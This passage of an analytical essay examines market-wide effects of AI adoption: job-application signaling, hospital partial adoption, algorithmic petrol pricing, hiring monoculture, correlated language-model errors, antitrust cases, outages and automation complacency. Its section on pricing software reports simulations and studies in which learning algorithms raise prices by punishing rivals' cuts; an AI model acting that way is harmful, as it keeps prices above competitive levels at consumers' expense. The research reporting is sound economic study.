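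In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) used 5.8 million applications for website programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023 to study the arrival of the same tool. Only workers with certain paid memberships could use it, so the researchers could compare workers with and without access. Access made letters more closely tailored to the job. It also raised the chance that an employer would reply by an estimated 5.2 per cent, although this result did not hold up in every check.

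After the tool arrived, the correlation between tailoring and employers' replies fell by 52 per cent. It fell for letters written both with and without the tool. Employers could not tell which letters came from the tool, so workers who tailored letters by hand also lost part of the benefit. As with the two insurers, other people's adoption made the old method worth less. The evidence that applicants now need AI is weaker, because the advantage of using it was small and uncertain.

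Employers turned to workers' records instead. The correlation between replies and the website's reputation score, which depends on past reviews, rose by 22 per cent. This may make it harder for newcomers to get a first job. Reputation may also be a poor substitute, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers can observe, including reputation, explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability. But they infer ability partly from the effort workers put into proposals, so their estimate may miss skills that have little to do with applying for work.

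To estimate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert modelled the pre-ChatGPT market and then removed the written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Average wages fell by 5 per cent, partly because workers had to compete more on price. The total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1 per cent, because workers saved the effort of writing and employers paid less.

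Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion after the tool arrived. Both this result and the simulation's can be right, because employers could make the same number of hires while choosing less able people. The simulation also removed the signal completely, whereas in the real market it only weakened, and Cui and colleagues observed just five months after the tool's launch. The simulation is therefore best read as an estimate of what could happen if written applications stopped being informative, while the observed results show that the market kept working in the first few months.

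More applications create work for employers too. Cui and colleagues cite a 45 per cent rise in applications on the job site LinkedIn in a year, which many people attribute largely to AI. An employer with more applications to read has more reason to buy screening software, possibly the same software its competitors use. Applicants then have more reason to tailor their applications to it.

Within a firm, managers can turn an expectation into an order. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer wanted engineers to use AI to double their output of merged code changes. A programmer was still free in principle to work without AI, but she would have had to double her output by hand, which was impractical.

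### When adoption stalls

A method can become common without everyone using it. In Cui and colleagues' study, about 65 per cent of the workers with access to the website's AI tool tried it at least once. Tailored letters lost much of their value even though the tool wrote only 17 per cent of all letters. These figures do not include workers who used ChatGPT directly.

Spread can also stop because people adopt only the part that benefits them. Ercole (2026), in *The partial adoption trap*, models this for AI in hospitals. His main example is software that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. Ercole calls it partial adoption when a doctor uses the software only to save time on paperwork. Genuine adoption means also changing appointments and clinic routines so that the hospital can treat more patients. That works only if enough colleagues do the same, because otherwise the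 booking system and administrative staff keep following the old timetable.

Suppose a doctor gains 3 and loses 1 from partial adoption. With genuine adoption, the doctor gains 2 directly and loses 5, but also receives a share of the whole clinic's improvement, worth 10 to the doctor, if enough doctors take part.

| Doctor's choice | Payoff if few colleagues reorganise | Payoff if enough colleagues reorganise |
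|---|---|---|
| Genuine adoption | −3 | 7 |
| Partial adoption | 2 | 2 |
| No adoption | 0 | 0 |

Suppose also that the clinic improves once effective adoption reaches 60 per cent, and that a partial adopter counts as one-fifth of a doctor who reorganises their work. Half of the doctors then have to reorganise, because the other half contribute only 10 percentage points. In Ercole's model, doctors gradually copy whichever choice is doing better. If fewer than half start by reorganising, those doctors give up and everybody ends with partial adoption. The hospital can then report that all its doctors use the software, although effective adoption is 20 per cent and the waiting list is no shorter.

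This differs from the insurers' game, where each insurer gained by adopting regardless of what its rival did. Doctors gain from the small change regardless of what others do, but they gain from the large change only if others join them. The large change therefore needs coordination, as the new payment system did.

Distrust can prevent genuine adoption. If doctors expect the hospital to keep most of the gains, for instance by filling the time they save with extra patients, their share might fall from 10 to 4. Genuine adoption would then be worth 1 to them even if everyone took part, less than the 2 from partial adoption. Ercole therefore recommends fixing each side's share in a contract before the software arrives. He also recommends introducing the software to whole teams, so that no doctor has to reorganise alone among colleagues who resent the change.

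A failed attempt may make the next one easier. Ercole assumes that the cost of reorganising falls while enough doctors take part and does not rise again if they stop, because people have forgotten some of the old routines. If a pilot lowered the cost from 5 to 3, the next attempt would start at 3. But if the pilot also convinced doctors that the hospital would break its promises, they could be harder to persuade than before.

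The model is purely theoretical, and Ercole has not fitted it to data from any hospital. It also assumes that partial adopters receive none of the clinic-wide benefit. If shorter queues helped every doctor equally, a partial adopter in a reorganised clinic would get 12 while a genuine adopter got 7, so doctors would have reason to let others do the reorganising. On these figures, that would remain true as long as reorganising had any cost. Full adoption would then be unstable, and the trap would be harder to escape than Ercole suggests. To test any version of the model, researchers would have to measure how far doctors had changed their appointments and routines, because counting software users would not show whether the clinic had reorganised.

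## What happens when a whole market uses the same optimiser

A hospital could find out whether it had fallen into Ercole's trap by checking how its own clinics worked. Other effects of a method arise only when competing firms use it too, so a trial at one firm cannot reveal them. Such a trial can understate or overstate the effect of the whole market using the method. A petrol station that tries pricing software alone may see no change in its profit margin, although margins would rise if its neighbours used it too. An employer that tries a screening algorithm alone may hire better people, but lose that benefit once its rivals buy the same algorithm.

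### Petrol stations in Germany

Software that sets prices automatically and learns from the results became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied its effect on stations' margins (the retail price minus the wholesale price) in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). They had very detailed price data, because German stations have had to report every price change to a public authority since 2013, but they did not know which stations had installed the software, or when.

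The researchers inferred which stations had adopted algorithmic pricing from sudden changes in the stations' behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), who worked on the study, describe the method in a summary with the same title, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers tracked how often each station changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to the crude oil price and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

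Adopters might have raised their margins anyway, since an ambitious manager, for instance, might both buy software and charge more. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for new technology, and that decision should not depend on the manager of any one station. Using this method, the researchers estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent on average, but the increase occurred only at stations with local competitors.

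In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 per cent when all the stations adopted algorithmic pricing, compared with markets where none had. Margins did not rise when only some of the stations adopted it. Frick (2026) summarises the same study in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* but gives an increase of almost a third, so the exact size of the increase is less certain than the difference between partial and full adoption.

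In a 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues, margins in two-station markets did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted, and Frick puts the timescale at a couple of years. Even a six-month trial at both stations would probably have shown no increase.

The weakest part of the study is how it infers which stations adopted. The 2021 draft used three measures instead of four and counted about 30 per cent of stations as adopters, so the count depends on the measures used. Both versions still found that margins rose only where every station had adopted. The researchers also could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same program, although Harrington (2024) reports that many German stations bought theirs from one supplier, a2i Systems.

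### How prices can rise without an agreement

Suppose two stations each earn €100 an hour when both charge a high price and €60 when both charge a low one. If one station undercuts the other, it earns €150 an hour until its rival responds. Both then charge the low price for ten hours before returning to the high one, and this price war costs the first station €400. If the rival takes twelve hours to respond, undercutting brings in an extra €600, which more than covers that loss. If the rival responds within an hour, undercutting brings in at most €50 extra. On these figures, undercutting pays only if the rival takes more than eight hours to respond.

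Software that checks competitors' prices all day can therefore keep prices high by responding fast. This may explain why one adopter was not enough to keep prices high in Germany. A station with the software could still profit by undercutting a neighbour who checked prices only twice a day, so the high price would not have lasted. Where every station had adopted the software, Clark and Ershov report that stations became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but not more likely to follow a price rise.

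Pricing programs can learn this strategy without being programmed to use it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated two competing firms whose programs learned prices by trial and error, using Q-learning. As Frick explains, each program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices both firms charged before. With 15 possible prices for each firm, there are 225 combinations of earlier prices and 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. The program tries a price, observes its profit, and adjusts the matching estimate slightly.

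At first, both programs choose many prices at random, so neither can learn to cooperate, because a rival that chooses at random doesn't respond to anything. As they rely more on their estimates, each can learn that the other follows a price cut with its own, so the extra profit from cutting soon disappears. The simulated firms ended up charging prices above the competitive level and punishing each other's cuts, without exchanging messages.

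### Whether the simulations describe real markets

Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about a million rounds to settle. German stations change prices about once an hour on average, so a million rounds would take about 114 years. Frick tried a newer learning method, which also uses each observed profit to update its estimates for similar prices. It could reach high prices within about 50,000 rounds, or just under six years. In 36 per cent of his simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made undercutting unprofitable. In the rest, a firm could typically have gained only a few hundredths of a per cent by changing its price, a gain that a real firm might never notice.

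Firms don't have to do all this learning in the market. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) notes that developers commonly train such programs against copies of themselves. Clark and Ershov say that petrol-pricing software starts by learning from past data. Such training weakens the objection that learning takes too long, but a program trained against its own copy may do worse against a different program. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), almost all studies assume that every firm runs the same algorithm. Researchers disagree about whether the high prices in these simulations come from coordination or merely from the way the programs explore.

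Programs can also raise prices through a shared mistake. Suppose a station that raises its price alone loses 10 per cent of its sales, but loses only 1 per cent if its neighbour does the same. If both stations' programs happen to test higher prices at the same time, each records a loss of 1 per cent and underestimates how strongly customers respond to price. The 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues mentions correlated mistakes as a possible alternative to collusion. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that even simple rules for responding to rivals can raise prices in a competitive market. A shop has little reason to cut its price if it knows that a rival's software will match the cut within minutes.

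Retailers can also coordinate prices without software that learns. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes the economist David Byrne's research in Melbourne, where six major retailers shared price information on a private platform. Margins there rose by about 30 per cent over seven years. The German study is good evidence that margins rose when all the stations in a small market adopted the software, but weaker evidence of why. Quick access to competitors' prices may have mattered as much as the software's ability to learn.

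### One ranking for every employer

A shared hiring algorithm can harm the firms that use it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. It models two firms that hire one person each. Each firm can have its own recruiters rank the candidates, or buy an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every customer the same list. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available on its list.

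Suppose one outstanding applicant applies to both insurers, and all the other applicants are equally ordinary. Each insurer's recruiters put her at the top of their list half the time, independently of the other insurer's recruiters. The algorithm puts her at the top 70 per cent of the time. When a list doesn't put her at the top, she is too far down for either insurer to hire her from it. The table gives the chance that one of the insurers hires her.

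| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer uses its own recruiters | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Insurer uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

If both insurers rely on their recruiters, the one that chooses first has a 50 per cent chance of hiring her. If it misses her, the other has the same chance. One of them therefore hires her 75 per cent of the time, which gives each a 37.5 per cent chance. If both use the algorithm, they share one list, so when it leaves her out, both miss her. One of them then hires her only 70 per cent of the time, which gives each a 35 per cent chance.

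Each insurer still does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, as with the advertising software. The first one to try it would see its chance rise from 37.5 to 52.5 per cent and could reasonably recommend it to everyone. The result would change once the rival bought it too, but not because of any flaw in the trial.

The harm depends on how accurate the algorithm is. If it found the applicant more than 75 per cent of the time, both insurers would be better off sharing it than relying on their own recruiters. If it found her less than two-thirds of the time, an insurer whose rival used it would do better with its own recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose and that will leave both worse off.

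The proof needs two conditions. When two equally accurate lists disagree about the best applicant, the top name on each list must be better, on average, than the second name on that list. A firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival uses a less accurate list. Both conditions hold in the example. The theorem shows that such an algorithm can exist, but it isn't evidence that employers have bought one.

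*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can be in a related hiring market. The price of anarchy compares the best possible total with the total that results when everyone acts in their own interest. In the insurers' example, the best arrangement is for exactly one insurer to use the algorithm, which gives a combined chance of 85 per cent instead of 70. The paper concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a serious risk to overall welfare in the markets it models, but leaves the question open for other models.

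These totals include only employers' gains. An applicant may suffer much more from a shared mistake. Suppose each of ten employers has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. All ten reject her about once in ten million cases if their mistakes are independent, but once in five if they all use the same algorithm.

### Different models with the same mistakes

Employers could avoid this by buying from different vendors, provided the products made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and Peng, 2025) tested whether language models do, using more than 350 of them. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

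Models shared more mistakes when they came from the same developer, had the same base architecture, or were individually more accurate. An employer that switches from one leading model to another may therefore get a less independent assessment than it would expect from the different brand names.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. This is higher than the figure in the earlier study, but the two studies used different questions and models, so the figures don't show that agreement has increased.

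The legal test also shows why asking several models may not help. If fifteen models were each right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. In the actual test, a vote among fifteen models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong one.

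When models appear to make the same mistake, the test may be at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 problems and found 160 problems that every model got wrong. On one of them, all 37 gave the same answer. Some of this agreement arose because the test was flawed, so researchers who want to measure how far models share errors have to check the questions on which the models agree most.

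### Why one firm cannot correct the result

An insurer that noticed the problem and went back to its own recruiters would reduce its chance of hiring the outstanding applicant from 35 to 32.5 per cent and raise its rival's from 35 to 52.5 per cent. Together the two would be more likely to hire her, but only the rival would benefit. Most firms would not notice the problem, because their records don't show whom their competitors would have chosen with a different list.

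Petrol stations have less reason to object, since drivers pay for the higher margins. And if a station cut its price to win customers, its neighbours would match the cut at once.

A second vendor could solve the insurers' problem, but Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that only one exists. If another sold an equally accurate algorithm whose mistakes were independent of the first's, an insurer that switched to it would raise its chance from 35 to 45.5 per cent, and its rival would gain just as much. Nobody would have to coordinate the change, because the insurer would benefit from switching on its own.

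The gain from switching shrinks if the algorithms share mistakes. If the new algorithm found the applicant in only 20 per cent of the cases that the old one missed, switching would raise the insurer's chance by 3 points, to 38 per cent. That may not justify rebuilding the pay bands, course lists and forecasts that depend on the old scores. Correlated errors therefore strengthen the lock-in that switching costs create, because they reduce the benefit of leaving a vendor.

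Concentration among suppliers makes shared mistakes more likely. If four vendors each have a quarter of a large market, two firms picked at random have a 25 per cent chance of using the same vendor. If one vendor has 70 per cent and three have 10 per cent each, the chance is 52 per cent. These figures may understate the overlap, since several vendors may build on the same underlying model.

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) warns that control of data and cloud computing may give large providers an advantage, and that companies supplying both the infrastructure and the finished service could shut out competitors. Customers could become more dependent on cloud providers as those providers build systems of AI agents into their platforms. But the OECD also notes that firms can differentiate themselves if they can access interoperable models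 and adapt them with their own data. The effect therefore depends partly on the terms suppliers set for adapting a model or switching to another supplier.

### Benefits of a common tool

Shared tools can also make markets more competitive. According to the OECD note, AI can lower the cost of searching for and comparing products, which puts pressure on sellers to offer better prices and quality. AI can also let small firms do work that used to require a large skilled staff, so new competitors can enter the market. These benefits may disappear if the system that ranks the products favours particular sellers.

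*The Digital Provide* (Robert Jensen, 2007) followed fishermen in Kerala, India, as mobile phones arrived between 1997 and 2001. Boats had usually landed their catch at the nearest market, so fish went to waste at some markets while others ran short. Once fishermen could phone ahead, prices became almost equal across markets and the waste stopped. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8 per cent and consumer prices fell by about 4 per cent. As in Germany, the market-wide effect depended on how many people used the technology, but in Kerala buyers benefited as well as sellers.

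Better forecasts can also break up coordination on prices. If software predicts that a station will have ten times its usual sales for one hour on Saturday, undercutting for that hour brings in €500 instead of €50, more than the €400 the price war costs. In their 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues cite theoretical work by Miklós-Thal and Tucker that finds this effect in some markets, though in others better forecasts make collusion easier. Assad and colleagues also found that stations without local competitors lowered their highest prices after adopting the software.

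In hiring, a shared algorithm can give equally good applicants the same answer, whereas two recruiters, or one recruiter on different days, may give them different answers. An auditor can also test the algorithm on thousands of invented applications. Any fault affects every firm that uses it until the vendor corrects it for all of them, so consistency is most valuable where somebody outside the firms regularly checks the results.

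### Courts and legislatures

Since no single firm can correct these effects, the remaining options are mostly rules for the whole market. Competition law generally prohibits agreements between competitors, not high prices as such, so it can easily deal with competitors who agree on a price and then use software to maintain it. In an early example cited in Bostoen's *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Law*, authorities in the United States and Britain acted against sellers who had fixed the price of posters on Amazon. But Clark and Ershov conclude that in most countries a firm does not break the law by deciding on its own to use pricing software, even if prices then rise.

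Shared software is harder to classify, because a supplier could coordinate its customers without them contacting each other, in what lawyers call a hub-and-spoke arrangement. American tenants alleged such an arrangement in more than twenty lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department brought its own case in August 2024, alleging that landlords gave RealPage confidential data that helped it align their rents. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to stop using competing landlords' confidential data when recommending rents, and to train its models on such data only once it is at least a year old.

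Hotel guests in Las Vegas sued hotel operators in January 2023 over a shared pricing program, but a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case in August 2025, in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*. The guests did not claim that the program pooled the hotels' confidential data, and the court held that the hotels had not restrained trade merely by licensing the same software. The contrast with RealPage suggests that American courts will pay more attention to whether competitors share private information than to how many of them use the same program.

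Two American states have passed laws on the subject. New York's law, in force since December 2025, bans software companies from coordinating rents among landlords and bans landlords from knowingly or recklessly using software that does this to set rents. California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers all industries. It bans using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans coercing another firm into adopting the price such an algorithm recommends.

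Neither approach would clearly cover the German petrol stations, whose prices are public by law and whose programs may have learned separately. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission suggested that, if evidence of harm emerged, firms accused of prohibited conduct might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it, and that the law might also cover software suppliers. Clark and Ershov propose that authorities find out which stations use which program and test suspect programs in simulated markets to see whether they punish price cuts. Such tests could miss some cases. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that prices can approach the monopoly level even when neither seller's strategy contains an explicit threat.

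A rule for a whole market can also have effects that its designers did not expect. In April 2026, with oil prices rising sharply, Germany limited petrol stations to one price increase a day, at noon. According to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, economists who compared wholesale and pump prices at 15,000 stations found that the rule had raised margins by five to six cents a litre. The rule did not regulate pricing software. ZEW's *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation*, from one of the institutes that did the research, says the estimate covers only a 14-day window around the change, so the increase may not have lasted.

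## How a standard practice drops out of sight

Economists could estimate how Germany's noon rule affected petrol margins because they knew what the margins were before it began. Few standard practices leave such a clear record. If every insurer has ranked applicants by score for ten years, most managers won't wonder whether the scores help, and one who does may have nothing to compare them with. A practice can drop out of sight like this because people treat it as infrastructure, because everyone now uses it, because newcomers have inherited its objective without discussing it, or because it works so well that people have stopped checking it.

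### Infrastructure and breakdown

Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, argue that whether something counts as infrastructure depends on who is using it and for what. A cook takes the water supply for granted while making dinner, but a plumber has to work on it. They list eight features of infrastructure, including that people don't have to set it up again for each task and that it builds on what is already there, as when companies lay optical cable along old railway lines. Newcomers learn to take it for granted as they join a group, and it becomes visible when it breaks.

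By this account, the insurer's scores are infrastructure for a recruiter who has never seen an application without a score, but not for the vendor's engineers, who think about the scores every day.

Star and Ruhleder interviewed and observed more than 100 biologists at 25 laboratories who were potential users of a new system for sharing research on a tiny worm. Most of those they asked liked the system, but most had not signed on, and many turned to the World Wide Web instead. The study is good evidence that users' approval does not turn a system into infrastructure. Star and Ruhleder also claim that infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks down. They offer everyday examples such as power cuts, but later large outages provide a better test.

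On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed its customers' Windows computers. Someone then had to repair each computer in person. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, and attributes the wide disruption to the use of CrowdStrike by large organisations. CrowdStrike's share of computers therefore greatly understated the world's dependence on it.

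Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured how the outage affected American hospitals. They used their existing system for scanning hospitals' internet addresses for signs of ransomware attacks, and compared each hospital's responses with its own from the previous two weeks. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34 per cent). Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patients, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. Staff could lose access to a scan because of a security program they may never have heard of.

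Chance cannot explain the result, since one type of connection to patient records failed 128 times that day, compared with an average of six times a day before. But staff may still have been able to use a service whose address stopped responding, and the researchers did not measure harm to patients. They also knew of no organisation that could monitor the country's hospital technology in near real time.

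A later outage showed how much work depends on email. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that when Microsoft 365 failed on 12 November 2026, British police forces could not receive online crime reports and a European bond repurchase stopped. It also reports that pharmacists warned of delays to prescriptions because the National Health Service's email relied on the affected systems.

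Sometimes a breakdown leaves the dependence unclear. On 3 September 2026, the AI services ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within the same few hours. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that Grok's developer blamed a failure at its Memphis data centre and apologised to partners it did not name. ITPro's *‘AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on’* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, rents computing capacity from Grok's developer. Anthropic said only that it had an infrastructure problem, and OpenAI blamed a routing error. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) notes that public information had not confirmed a common cause.

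An insurer that kept Grok as a backup for Claude could therefore have lost both that morning without learning whether they relied on the same building. Some users suspected that ChatGPT had problems because people were switching to it from Claude and Grok. If they were right, a backup that works for one firm may fail when every firm switches to it at once.

### When nobody is left to compare

Suppose 100 insurers each hire 100 people a year, and 15 per cent of recruits leave within twelve months. Ranking applicants by score would reduce that share by 3 percentage points. While insurers are adopting the scores, wages rise in other industries, which raises the share who leave by 6 points at every insurer.

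| | Leavers, insurers with scores | Leavers, insurers without scores | Apparent effect of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone adopts | – | 15% | – |
| 50% have adopted, wages have risen | 18% | 21% | 3 points fewer leavers |
| 100% have adopted, wages have risen | 18% | – | 3 points more leavers |

At 50 per cent adoption, comparing insurers that use scores with those that don't correctly shows whether the method helps, provided that the two groups are otherwise similar. The comparison would still miss anything that affected both groups, such as applicants learning to write for the software. At 100 per cent, insurers can compare their results only with those from the past, and a method that helps appears to do harm. If wages elsewhere had fallen instead of rising, a useless method could have looked excellent.

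The comparison becomes unreliable well before the last insurer adopts. With 5,000 recruits in each group, the margin of error on the 3-point difference is about 1.6 points. At 99 per cent adoption, only 100 people a year are hired without scores, and the margin is about 8 points. The one remaining insurer is probably unusual in other ways.

For a similar reason, Demirer and colleagues had to compare users of AI coding tools with developers from the previous year. Researchers who repeat the study later will have to go further back for a comparison, to years that differed in more than the use of AI.

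An outage briefly creates a new group of non-users, but comparing them with users will probably exaggerate the system's benefit. Staff who lose a system overnight have no practised alternative, so they will probably do worse than staff who never had it.

The insurers could preserve a proper comparison by hiring a random 5 per cent of recruits without scores. If the scores work as well as in the example, each insurer would lose only one extra recruit about every seven years. The comparison would take years to become precise, with a margin of error of 3.7 points after one year and 1.8 after four. Finance would also need another way to set these recruits' pay, since it now uses the scores.

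### Inherited objectives

A measurement is useful only if somebody has decided what to measure. The insurer's hiring team bought its software to save days, and the vendor might have designed the scores to predict managers' ratings of new staff. The planning group later used the scores to forecast who would leave. It had discussed neither aim but inherited both, much as people who consult a published ranking inherit its formula.

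In *The Gravity of Optimization*, Zheng (2026) argues that AI makes a standard practice more likely to drop out of sight. People question a new tool while it is awkward and makes obvious mistakes. As it becomes convenient, they stop asking what its designers chose to optimise, and the objective becomes a default. Optimisation can make a ranking more consistent, but it cannot establish whether people should be ranked. If nobody examines the goal, it will come from the market, the available data or whatever is easiest to measure. Zheng accepts that automation is often useful but wants people to keep asking about its aims, even if that slows them down.

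The essay presents an argument without data, and nobody seems to have tested it directly for AI. Older experiments test whether people adopt a standard they had no part in choosing. In *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition through Several Generations of a Laboratory Microculture* (1961), Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell asked small groups in a dark room to judge how far a point of light moved. The light was stationary but appeared to drift in the dark. The first groups included the researchers' accomplices, who gave greatly exaggerated estimates. The researchers then replaced the members one at a time. Newcomers still gave inflated estimates for about four or five generations after the last accomplice left, although the estimates gradually returned to what people report when nobody influences them.

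Lynne Zucker used the same illusion in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence* (1977). She told some participants that they were working in an organisation. She told others the same thing and added that the person before them held a titled position in it. Both descriptions made people more likely to adopt the earlier estimates and pass them on, and the one with the title had the stronger effect.

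These experiments support Zheng's claim that people can inherit a standard without discussing it, but they also show that the standard can fade. Participants could correct the estimates a little by relying on what they saw. A recruiter whose target is days to shortlist has less evidence that the target needs correcting, because a fast shortlist of poor candidates still meets it. Inherited objectives may therefore last longer at work than in the laboratory, though neither experiment tested this.

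### Why people stop checking

People can know what a system is for and still fail to notice its mistakes. Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this with a simple flight simulator. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. Participants had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. After about twenty minutes, those with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of the missed faults than the others. But when monitoring the gauges was their only task, participants caught missed faults efficiently whether or not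 reliability varied.

The participants could therefore check the automation, but they attended to other work when the automation seemed predictable. In a 2010 review of such experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it. An office worker who checks AI output between other tasks is in a similar position, although laboratory sessions last hours rather than years.

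Checking less can also be sensible. Suppose a claims handler takes five minutes to check a payment decision made by software, and her time costs £30 an hour. If one decision in 20 is wrong, finding each error costs £50 on average. If the software improves until one in 200 is wrong, finding each error costs £500. Checking every decision then wastes money unless the average error costs more than £500.

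She could instead check a random sample. If the software makes 4,000 decisions a year, checking 200 of them takes about 17 hours and should turn up one error. If the error rate went back to one in twenty, the same sample should turn up about ten, so she would notice the change. If she stopped checking altogether, she would find out only from customer complaints, and customers rarely report overpayments.

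### Delegating without verifying

The handler's calculation changes if somebody else bears the consequences of the errors. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, the same situation that led both insurers to buy advertising software. A user can either verify AI output where necessary or accept it with little scrutiny. Hila specifies only the order of the payoffs, and the figures here are one example that fits that order.

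| User's choice | Payoff if others verify | Payoff if others delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | 4 | 1 |
| Delegate without verifying | 5 | 2 |

Delegating always scores one point more, so everyone delegates and ends up with 2 points instead of 4. In Hila's account, users who would prefer to verify feel pressure to stop, because colleagues who don't verify produce more. Errors then spread, and people become less able to evaluate what they receive.

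Hila also adapts Arthur's model of increasing returns. If *n* people use AI in this way, each gets

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn,

where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, and r is the gain from using the same method as one more person. Arthur kept a product's basic value fixed, but Hila assumes that quality falls as adoption grows. Suppose C is 2 and quality falls from 100 to 50 as adoption rises from zero to 100 per cent. If r is 0.3 per percentage point, a user's payoff rises from 50 to 55, so delegation becomes more attractive even as the results get worse. If r is 0.1, the payoff falls to 35.

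The equation leaves out what a user would get by verifying, so it cannot show that anyone would keep delegating at 35. Hila gets that result by assuming that the payoffs are ordered as in the prisoner's dilemma. Hila also assumes that quality declines, but describes the decline in two ways. In the equation, quality falls from the first adopter onwards, but in the text it may rise at first and fall only after adoption passes a threshold. The paper has no data or simulation to show which version is right, or whether quality falls at all.

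A modest change to the payoffs removes the dilemma. If an employer traced errors to the people who let them through and deducted 2 points from each delegating user, delegating would score 3 or 0, while verifying would still score 4 or 1. Hila recognises that institutions can do this through audits and disclosure rules, and describes lock-in as only one of three possible outcomes. In another, a minority of users remains careful, so delegation never becomes universal. Lock-in itself may break down if undetected errors become common enough. The model therefore explains how a decline in checking could reinforce itself, but it gives no reason to think this outcome more likely than the other two.

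### When it is useful not to notice

Much of the value of a working system is that people don't have to think about it. A cook who tested the water before every meal would delay the meal and gain very little. Most standard practices are similar, and an organisation that reconsidered every settled question each year would have little time for anything else.

The cook can safely ignore the pipes because plumbers and the water company look after them. Ignoring a standard practice is safe as long as someone who could fix a fault is still watching for it. A recruiter doesn't need to think about how the scores work if someone else at the insurer regularly compares them with how recruits turn out. But if everyone assumes that the vendor does this, and the vendor checks only that the software is running, nobody will notice when the scores no longer predict who will be good at the job.

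Sudden failures are easier to notice than gradual ones. People noticed the problem with the CrowdStrike update within hours because computers stopped working. If the insurer gradually comes to need negotiators instead of claims handlers, the software will still produce a shortlist on time. Recruits will be slightly less suited to the work each year, and managers may blame the labour market, since every other insurer that uses the scores will have the same difficulty.

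## Why going back costs more than going forward

Suppose the insurer's managers notice that the scores no longer identify suitable recruits, and decide to stop using the scores. Going back to the way the company hired before is often harder than the original change, though the managers may expect it to be simple. A system shows hysteresis when removing the cause of a change does not restore the earlier state. Physicists use the word for iron that stays magnetised after they switch off the magnetic field.

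A small addition to Arthur's second example produces the same effect. Product A is worth 10 points to an insurer plus 0.1 for each earlier buyer of A, and product B is worth 4 plus 0.3 for each earlier buyer of B. Suppose 7 of A's 10 points come from an introductory discount. Without the discount, the first insurer would compare 3 with 4 and buy B, and every later insurer would do the same. With the discount, every insurer buys A. After 50 sales, the vendor ends the discount. A is now worth 3 + 5 = 8 to the next insurer and B is still worth 4, so the insurer still buys A. Ending the discount does not reverse its effect, and the vendor would have to add a surcharge of more than 4 points before anyone chose B.

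### What it costs to bring back the alternative

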